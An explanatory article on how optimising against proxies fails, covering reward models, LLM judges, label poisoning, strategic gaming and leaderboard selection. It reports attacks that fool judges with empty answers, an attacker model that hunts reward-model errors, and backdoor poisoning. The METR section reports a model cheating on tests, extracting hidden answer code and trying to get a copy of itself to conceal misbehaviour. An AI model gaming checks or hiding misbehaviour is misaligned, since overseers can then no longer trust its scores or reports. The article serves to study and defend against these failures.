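*Dissecting Performative Prediction* warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. One reason to distinguish them is that predictions can also make themselves true. If a widely read forecast predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The framework also covers people who deliberately change their behaviour to get a better score, such as loan applicants who rearrange their finances.

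More frequent retraining helps against an outside change but may prolong the swings in the second navigation example, so developers need to know which kind of change they face. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect changes that a model's own predictions have caused.

### When people's preferences change

The objective can change too. People may tire of a style they once liked, learn more about a subject or need something different. A reward model trained on their old comparisons then becomes less accurate, even if the outputs and the facts stay the same.

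Some changes last only as long as a labelling session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a temporary but systematic change in labellers can affect a reward model and then the policy. A small bias in the labels can become a much larger one in the policy. Suppose that tired labellers choose the shorter of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores the shorter answer 0.2 higher. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so it writes that answer 88% of the time instead of 50%. The actual effect depends on the capacity of the models and how developers train them.

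A harder problem arises when the system changes the preferences that its score depends on. Suppose a video site shows crime and science videos, and the share of visitors who prefer crime rises linearly from 20% when the page shows only science to 80% when it shows only crime. The site predicts what share of visitors prefer crime and fills that share of the page with crime videos.

The site's only objective throughout is to match its visitors' tastes. It starts with a prediction of 20%, which raises the actual share to 32%. Retraining raises the prediction to 32% and the actual share to 39%, and the process settles at 50%.

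The site's prediction error is also highest at this stable point. The site codes a preference for crime as 1 and a preference for science as 0, and measures the squared error of its prediction for each visitor. The average is 0.25 at the stable point, but 0.20 if the site predicts 0% or 100% and fills the page to match. A site that took its own influence into account could therefore lower its error by making its visitors more alike. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies this kind of side effect. It notes that minimising performative risk changes both the predictions and the later data, and that the effects accumulate as developers release successive models.

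A proxy based on visitors' later satisfaction gives the same score to a page that serves their tastes as to one that replaces them. An all-science page suits 80% of visitors by their original preferences, and an all-crime page suits 20%. By the preferences they have afterwards, each page suits 80%.

The true objective V is therefore undefined until somebody decides which preferences count. There are several candidates:

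- Preferences from before the system had any influence. These give no reward for manipulation. But they also give no credit to a music course that teaches people to enjoy opera, and people may have no earlier view about something they had never met.
- Present preferences, updated at each step. These respect people's changes of mind, but the video site followed this rule and still moved its visitors from 20% to 50%.
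- Preferences after the system has acted. These take learning into account and reward manipulation equally.
- The preferences people would have had without the system. A comparison group can help to estimate these, although other influences would have shaped them too, and they are not always better ones.
- Preferences that people would endorse with good information and time to reflect. This comes closest to separating education from manipulation, but it is expensive to measure, and a persuasive system could influence the reflection as well.

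A cautious designer might allow only the actions that all of these standards approve. In the example, that would permit the all-science page, but in general it would rule out much teaching and advice, since a change that a student is later glad of may go against the student's original preferences. The choice of standard depends partly on the stakes. Following present tastes may be acceptable for music recommendations, while for political news there is a stronger case for protecting people's earlier views from the system's influence.

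This also limits what relabelling can achieve. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model that has not seen the policy's new outputs, but if the labellers have been using the system, their labels may reflect its influence on their preferences. The retrained reward model will then treat that influence as part of the objective. Developers could test for this by also collecting labels from a randomly chosen group that has not used the system. A difference between the groups would reveal the influence, but not whether it had made people's preferences better or worse.

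## What happens when someone works against the proxy?

In the example with one disastrous candidate among 10,000, a random search needed thousands of draws to have a good chance of finding it. Someone who knew about that candidate could submit it straight away, so the proxy's low average error would offer no protection.

Let R be the set of candidates that an adversary is able and willing to produce. The developer then needs to know the worst-case error, which is the largest value of X in R. A better proxy can reduce this error, and so can shrinking R, for example by keeping the answers to a test where test takers can't reach them.

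An adversary can change a classifier's output far more than random changes of the same size typically do, as a small example from Hendrycks shows. The classifier multiplies each of ten numbers by a weight of 1 or −1, adds the results, and converts the sum into the probability that an input belongs to class A. For one input the sum is −3, which gives 5%. An adversary may change each number by 0.5, up or down. Raising the numbers with weight 1 and lowering those with weight −1 adds 5 to the sum, which brings it to 2 and the probability to 88%. Random changes of the same size would push the sum above zero only about 1% of the time. The adversary's effect grows in proportion to the number of values in the input, while the typical effect of random changes grows with its square root, so an adversary can change the output a lot when the input is an image or a long text.

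Four kinds of adversary matter in practice:

- Outsiders write inputs that a finished proxy will misjudge, as spammers do.
- Contributors corrupt the examples or labels from which developers build the proxy.
- People and firms change their behaviour to improve the scores they receive.
- The policy itself finds errors during training. It needs no hostile motive, because training reinforces whatever scores highly.

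Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had their own goals from agents who acquired a goal because somebody offered a reward, as Hanoi's rat breeders did. The first kind can do damage without faking any score. Suppose a recruiter wants an employer to hire the recruiter's friends. The recruiter sends equal numbers of friends and strangers, but picks friends who interview better than they work and strangers who interview worse than they work. The employer then hires mostly friends, even though nobody lied in an interview.

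### Inputs that fool a learned judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how often language-model judges accept answers with no content. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and one of ten empty responses, such as a stray symbol or a phrase that introduces a solution and then stops. The table gives the share accepted on a test set of mixed subjects.

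| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |

An adversary can choose the response, so the last column is the relevant one. Even that column can understate the risk. General-Verifier's worst case in the table is 26.7%, but it accepted one empty response 66.8% of the time on a set of mathematics problems.

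The larger judge did worse in both model families, although the experiments on judge size described earlier mostly favoured larger judges. This may be because a capable judge solves the problem itself and then compares its own solution with the reference, overlooking the empty response. That explanation would fit the paper's finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

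Zhao and colleagues then retrained two Qwen models as judges, using 160,000 labelled answers plus 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. On the mixed-subject test, the new judges accepted each empty response at most 0.2% of the time, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. However, a judge trained without the cut-off answers accepted each empty response at most 0.5% of the time on that test. The extra examples mattered more on a second set of open-ended questions, where the judge trained without them accepted some empty responses over 10% of the time. The larger retrained judge still accepted some of those responses about 5% of the time, which is higher than the paper's term "near-zero" suggests.

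Empty answers are a crude attack, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a broader test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models. Judges were vulnerable across many tasks and model families. Attacks worked better on tasks such as translation than on mathematics, probably because an attacker can change a text's style without having to keep an argument coherent. Changing only the wording of the judge's instructions changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a robustness figure for a model means little unless the prompt is also reported.

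### Training a model to find the errors

Instead of trying a fixed list of inputs, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to find a reward model's mistakes. The attacker writes a response y, and two reward models score it. If the target's score R₁(y) is above the average for ordinary responses, the attacker earns

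R₁(y) − λR₂(y)

where R₂ is the second reward model and λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates highly and the other reward model rates poorly.

In a test with a gold reward model, an attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one and the gold model scored it below. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. A policy overoptimised against the same target, by training for three times as long as was useful, succeeded on 7.6%. Against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time, as judged by people and other language models. Some of its responses were obviously bad, with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

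The remedy is adversarial training, which adds about 1,000 pairs to the training comparisons, each with an ordinary response as the winner and an attack as the loser. The reward model is then retrained from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit the reward model. Hendrycks warns that adversarial training often harms performance elsewhere, but Bukharin and colleagues report better policies as well as more robust reward models.

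This is good evidence of protection against one kind of attack, but others might still succeed. This attack also can't find errors that the two reward models share, like the bias towards lists in the ensemble experiments. If both overrate lists by 3 points and λ is 1.5, a list changes the attacker's reward by 3 − 1.5 × 3 = −1.5, so the attacker learns to avoid lists.

In the same paper, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05) and a strong negative correlation among the attacker's responses (−0.70). A large disagreement is thus a sign of a bad response, but penalising every small disagreement mostly adds noise.

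### Poisoned labels

An adversary who can contribute to the training data can create an error instead of searching for one. For example, suppose a reward model is trained on 100,000 honest comparisons, and in 20 of them a rare phrase appears in one of the two outputs. The phrase makes no difference to quality, so the output with it wins 10 times and loses 10. If an adversary adds 500 comparisons in which the output with the phrase always wins, the totals become 510 wins and 10 losses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the phrase then adds log(510/10), or about 3.9 points, to an output's reward.

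If 0.5% of the labels were wrong at random, every score difference in the data would shrink by about 1%. The poisoned labels are also 0.5% of the data, but they leave nearly everything else unchanged, so a test on ordinary comparisons would barely detect them. Yet with a KL penalty of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by 51², or 2,601, which would raise its frequency from one output in 10,000 to about one in five.

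A filter that discards labels that differ from those of similar examples would probably miss the poisoned labels, because they agree with each other. Developers would do better to limit how many labels any one contributor can supply and to check features that win suspiciously often.

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Hendrycks gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls access to a building and works normally unless someone wears a certain item of clothing. He cites evidence that relatively few poisoned examples can be enough, and notes that models derived from a poisoned one may inherit the fault. Large training sets scraped from the internet make the attack easier, because anyone can upload material to the sites that developers copy.

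### People who respond to being scored

Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two players. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person sees the rule and may then change their features at a cost. The institution wants to accept those who deserved it before they made any change.

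Suppose passing is worth 1 and each faked point of score subtracts c from that value. Someone with a true score x below the threshold t must fake t − x points to pass. Faking is worthwhile if c(t − x) is less than 1, so everyone within 1/c points below the threshold fakes and passes.

Suppose that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that applicants with 60 or more deserve to pass, and that c = 0.1. Applicants will then fake up to 10 points. The last column gives the average cost of passing for deserving applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden.

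| Threshold | True scores of those who fake | Undeserving but accepted (share of all applicants) | Deserving but rejected (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50–60 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 65 | 55–65 | 5% | 0% | 0.03 |
| 70 | 60–70 | 0% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 80 | 70–80 | 0% | 10% | 0.50 |

A threshold of 70 gives the institution perfect decisions, but deserving applicants with scores between 60 and 70 must now fake points to be accepted. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on the cost, any threshold that makes the institution more accurate than the naive one also increases the social burden.

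The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to raise their scores. If one group pays 0.2 per point, its members can fake only 5 points. At a threshold of 70, those with true scores between 60 and 65 are rejected although they deserve to pass. The group's social burden is 0.25, twice that of the other group. No single threshold gives the right decision for both groups.

Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold put more of them below it. In their calculations, the gap in burden between the two groups grew as the threshold rose. They used real repayment data but assumed how difficult it is to raise a score. Their model also assumes that no change an applicant makes is a real improvement. If applicants respond to a higher threshold by paying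 off debts or by studying, some of their effort does lead to real improvement, and the case against raising the threshold is weaker.

An institution can sometimes avoid the trade-off by using features that are hard to fake. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious site would defeat the message's purpose. In experiments on spam from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that a classifier designed around how hard features are to change beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were wrong.

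A nearly optimal rule can be found efficiently if the cost of a change is roughly the price of the new features minus the price of the old. With more complicated costs, even a good approximation to the best rule is NP-hard to find, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time on large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, which no small change improves. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable alternative because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

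### Selective submission to a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by letting users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate ranking for images.

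Choosing the best of many noisy scores produces the optimizer's curse. To measure it, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, so they were no evidence of a fault. It also objected to a simulation in which testing 10 versions gained about 100 points, saying that the gain depended on a spread between versions that the critics had chosen arbitrarily. The critics' paper is also inconsistent about the gain, since elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes came in. It added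 that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

The intervals for the identical model were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is more than Arena's estimate and far less than 100 points. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of comparisons, but the lead can move it past several competitors. Both sides are therefore partly right, because the difference was ordinary noise but was still enough to change the ranking.

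Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not of picking the version that voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because the ranking helps companies find their best models. That is true if votes closely track quality. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped the central point that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the ranking and hide useful information.

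Companies with many models in the ranking also receive more of the data it produces. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, and 83 open-weight models together about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this benchmark uses only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product.

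### When the policy is the adversary

A policy under evaluation may be able to access the system that scores it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Here V is the model's ability to do the work within the rules, and U is its score from automatic checks.

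GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
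|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of these treatments recovers V. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

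More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which row to believe, because the problem is different from random error in the checks. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had a right to review the post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

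### Updating the proxy

The obvious way to stop an exploit is to change the proxy. Two rounds of retraining were enough to defeat the attack of Bukharin and colleagues. But people and policies can search for a new exploit after each change, and the standard may have to keep rising to stay useful. Hendrycks calls this proxy inflation.

Suppose applicants in the admissions example learn from each other, so that faking a point becomes easier and c falls. The institution must then raise its threshold, 60 + 1/c, to keep making perfect decisions.

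| Cost of faking a point | Threshold needed | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 0.025 | 100 | 0.50 |

The institution accepts the same people in every row. Reported scores rise, but nobody becomes more deserving, and the cost to deserving applicants is four times as high in the last row as in the first. The threshold cannot go above 100, the top of the scale. At a cost of 0.02, even that threshold lets in applicants with true scores between 50 and 60.

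A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes a paper that finds similar pressures in biology and economics. Peahens choose mates partly by their feathers, and peacocks have evolved ever larger ones even when this reduces their own fitness. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer, once paid typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing a single key. According to the paper, the pressure arises when agents are rewarded for a proxy and have many ways to raise it without serving the goal, and by default it continues until the proxy no longer tracks the goal at all. The admissions example suggests that this claim is too strong, because an inflated score can still identify the right people as long as faking it stays hard enough, although this takes more and more effort.

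Updating a proxy to make faking harder therefore does more good than only raising the standard. A school could stop counting books and ask applicants to discuss one they had read. Similarly, labelling empty answers as wrong means a policy must write at least a plausible solution to earn the reward. Milli and colleagues suggest raising a threshold gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule, and an early increase burdens people who deserve to pass before much gaming has begun.

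Updates also fix only the exploits that somebody has noticed. Suppose a policy has 100 ways to cheat and its developers' monitoring detects 80. If the developers train those 80 away, detected cheating falls to zero, but the 20 undetected ways remain. METR raises this concern about future models and says it could become more worried if they showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions there. But in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

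## How does a fixed budget limit what a proxy can deliver?

A larger proxy, more labels, repeated measurements and retraining after each exploit require money or computing time. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it among these uses, and then decide how hard to optimise against the resulting proxy.

### Three parts of learning error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a learned model's error into three parts. Let f* be the best possible predictor of the labels, with no restriction on its form. A trained model does worse than f* by the sum of these amounts:

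- Approximation error is the gap between f* and the best model in the chosen family, such as all networks of a given size and design.
- Estimation error arises because the developer has only a finite set of examples. The model that fits them best usually isn't the one that would do best on new cases.
- Optimisation error arises because training stops before it reaches the best fit.

The table shows how the developer's choices affect each part.

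| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of models | Falls | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| More examples | Same | Falls | Varies | Rises |
| Less exact training | Same | Same | Rises | Falls |

The right balance depends on which resource runs out first. If examples run out first, which Bottou and Bousquet call a small-scale problem, the developer can train until the optimisation error is negligible and only has to choose the model size. If time runs out first, which they call a large-scale problem, the developer may do better with a smaller model, fewer examples or less exact training. "Scale" here refers to the limiting resource, not the size of the model.

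Suppose a model with d parameters, trained on M examples, has an approximation error of 1/d, an estimation error of d/M and an optimisation error of zero. Training takes d × M steps, and the developer has 10,000 examples.

| Time limit | Plan | Parameters | Examples used | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best size | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
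| 100,000 steps | Best balance | 37 | 2,700 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 steps | Use every example | 10 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 steps | Keep the large model | 100 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

Under the time limit, the best plan leaves almost three-quarters of the examples unused. Using all of them would require a model so small that the total error would more than double.

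A time limit also favours crude training methods. A batch method reads every example before each update, while a stochastic method updates the model after reading a single random example. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2018), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, compare the two by assuming that the total error is roughly 1/M + ε, where M is the number of examples and ε is the optimisation error. Stochastic training takes time proportional to 1/ε, however many examples there are, so the developer can use as many as the time allows. The error after time T is then proportional to 1/T. Batch training takes time proportional to M·log(1/ε), so its lowest error after time T is proportional to (log T + 1)/T. At T = 1,000,000 that is about 15 times larger, if the constants are equal. The constants often differ, and Bottou and colleagues warn of a large gap between such calculations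 and practice.

In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2022) find that parameters and examples should grow in proportion when the computation budget is large. They measure computation as parameters multiplied by examples, so a hundredfold budget allows ten times as many of each. Their analysis also suggests devoting a larger share to parameters as the inputs become more complex, which might apply to a reward model that has to judge longer outputs. However, they studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data, and their experiments used at most about 150,000 examples. In the illustration above, the best number of examples grows instead as the square of the number of parameters, so the right ratio depends on how quickly each error falls. Developers usually have to estimate it from small training runs.

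### What the split covers in a reward model

A reward model can have all three kinds of error. A network that can only count words has a large approximation error. If polite answers happen to win most of 500 comparisons, the reward model may overrate politeness, which is an estimation error. If training stops after too few updates, the scores stay close to their starting values, which is an optimisation error.

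Labels often run out before computing time does. When Gao and colleagues compared proxies of different sizes, for example, they trained each one on 90,000 comparisons, which is very little text by the standards of language models. Training a reward model with billions of parameters can therefore be a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense. The larger proxies in that experiment did better on the same comparisons, although the table above might suggest choosing a small network to limit the estimation error. This is probably because a larger language model starts with more useful knowledge from its earlier training. The simple trade-off assumes that a model learns everything from the labelled examples.

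The split also leaves out much of the proxy error X. The benchmark f* is the best predictor of the labels, so if labellers favour flattery, f* scores it highly too. X could therefore be large even if all three errors were zero. The three errors are also averages over outputs like those in the training data, but optimisation moves the policy towards other outputs.

### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

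A low learning error does not by itself show how much true value the labels can buy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias address that question directly. They conclude that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

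Their theory uses a simple model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and the true value of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The developer picks M pairs without knowing any of the values, and learns which response in each pair is better. The starting policy also chooses without knowing the values, so it averages μ. The gain Δ is the amount by which the optimised policy beats μ, and for any policy

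Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The probability p represents how useful comparisons made for one prompt are for another. If p = 1, every labelled response is a possible answer to every prompt, whereas if p = 0.01, only 1% of them are relevant to the next prompt.

The proof establishes a separate limit for each budget:

1. *The KL budget.* Let R be the true value of the chosen response. Under the starting policy, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0. By a standard inequality, the average of a quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old policy. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).
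2. *The comparisons.* M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Values are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected lead over μ of the best labelled response that is relevant to the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of these. The same kind of argument about exponentials bounds the best of them at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the 1 allows for the option of gaining nothing.

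The second step would hold even if the labels gave every value exactly, so neither a larger proxy nor longer training can raise this ceiling. The table gives the ceiling when K is not the limit and the KL divergence at which the two limits are equal.

| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Limits equal at | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Limits equal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 7.1 nats | 2.3σ | 2.6 nats |
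| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 nats | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats |

If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on what the proxy can deliver from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a 37% increase for 500 times as many labels. If only 1% of responses are relevant (p = 0.01), the same change raises the ceiling by 84%, because the first 600 comparisons include only about a dozen relevant responses.

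Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the ceiling by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the developer can rank 774 responses, and the best of them should be about 3.2σ above the mean. As both budgets grow, the ratio of the ceiling to this gain approaches at most √2, because log √M is half of log M. A knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons would find the best of 300,001 responses, at about 4.6σ. The theory doesn't cover such tournaments, because it assumes that the developer chooses all pairs in advance, and a tournament needs the results of each round to set up the next. Random label errors of the Bradley–Terry kind don't change the ceiling or the logarithmic growth, but the developer may need more comparisons before the growth becomes visible.

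The assumption of independent values is strong, because it means that learning about one response never helps in judging another, whereas people train reward models to generalise to new outputs. If true value depended on one simple rule, the proxy might learn it from a few hundred comparisons, and only the KL limit would remain. The probability p allows for some generalisation, but only between prompts. The ceiling is therefore not guaranteed to hold for all reward models, so it needed an experimental test.

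### Testing the law

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Arena's data and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 10 dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, making one pass over each dataset.

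They tested every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential rule for a KL penalty. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of optimisation.

They then fitted the formula a + b·f(M) to these peaks, trying four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains, for some of the ten settings. In the noisy runs, they drew labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

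| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, so returns on labels diminish steeply. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favoured √log M. The R² values of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract cover only the runs with exact labels, and the noisy runs had values from 94.7% to 96.3%.

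The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range. Halfway along, it differs from a straight line by only about 4% of the total rise. The choice of formula matters more for forecasts. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, the √log M formula predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the rise already seen, while the log M formula predicts 111%.

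The fits also test only the shape of the law, because a and b could take any value. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of at most 8.0 nats. If p had been 1 and the policy had reached the ceiling, gains would have stopped rising at about 1,500 comparisons. They kept rising well beyond that, so either p was below about 0.005 or the gains were far below the ceiling.

There are several other reasons for caution:

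- No humans took part. Random errors in gold labels also don't imitate a bias that many people share.
- Nobody trained a policy. Both methods choose among responses that the starting policy had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can move further away.
- The datasets grew by adding prompts. The smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.
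- The gold scores determined the best strength of optimisation for each proxy. A developer without gold scores might stop in the wrong place and gain less.
- The gold scores were not normally distributed on four prompts that the researchers checked. They had fewer very high values than a normal distribution would, although the law fitted anyway.

### Choosing the KL budget

The practical rule is to let K grow with log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats to the budget, and a tenfold increase adds about 2.3. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

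For best-of-n, n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the KL divergence is close to log n − 1 for large n. If a developer with 10,000 comparisons got the best results from best-of-64, best-of-640 would be sensible to try with 100,000.

The rule gives the rate of growth but not the starting point, because nobody knows p beforehand. The developer has to find the peak at least once by carefully checking the true value. The rule may also not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

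The warning about larger budgets comes from experience with trained reward models, not from the theorem. In the proof, the proxy scores each response at its expected true value given the labels, so there are no overrated outputs for extra optimisation to select.

### Early stopping with a bound on the proxy's error

Another way to limit optimisation is based on how far the proxy and the true reward could differ. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which it increases fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. If θ is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

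At first, training moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so when one reaches zero, the policy has to turn and move along the boundary of what is possible. After several turns, it may be moving in a direction that lowers the true reward.

Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's, so the true reward could be falling if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ by dividing the proxy's gain per unit of distance by its gain per unit of distance when nothing blocks the way. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training as soon as this ratio falls below sin θ. (Their printed pseudocode reverses the inequality.) Training stops when the gain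 has fallen to 17% of the unblocked rate for a θ of 10 degrees, 50% for 30 degrees, and 87% for 60 degrees.

The rule works in the example of 10,000 candidates, one of which is worthless but scores 10 on the proxy. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 19 degrees. The policy starts from equal probabilities, always moves in the direction of fastest gain, and stops after dropping 73% of the candidates. It then picks the worthless candidate 2.5% of the time and has an average true value of 0.89. But if the developer believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the rule would never trigger, and the policy would eventually choose the worthless candidate every time.

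Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random problems with up to 512 states. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the true reward never fell from an earlier peak, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They lost this reward because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising.

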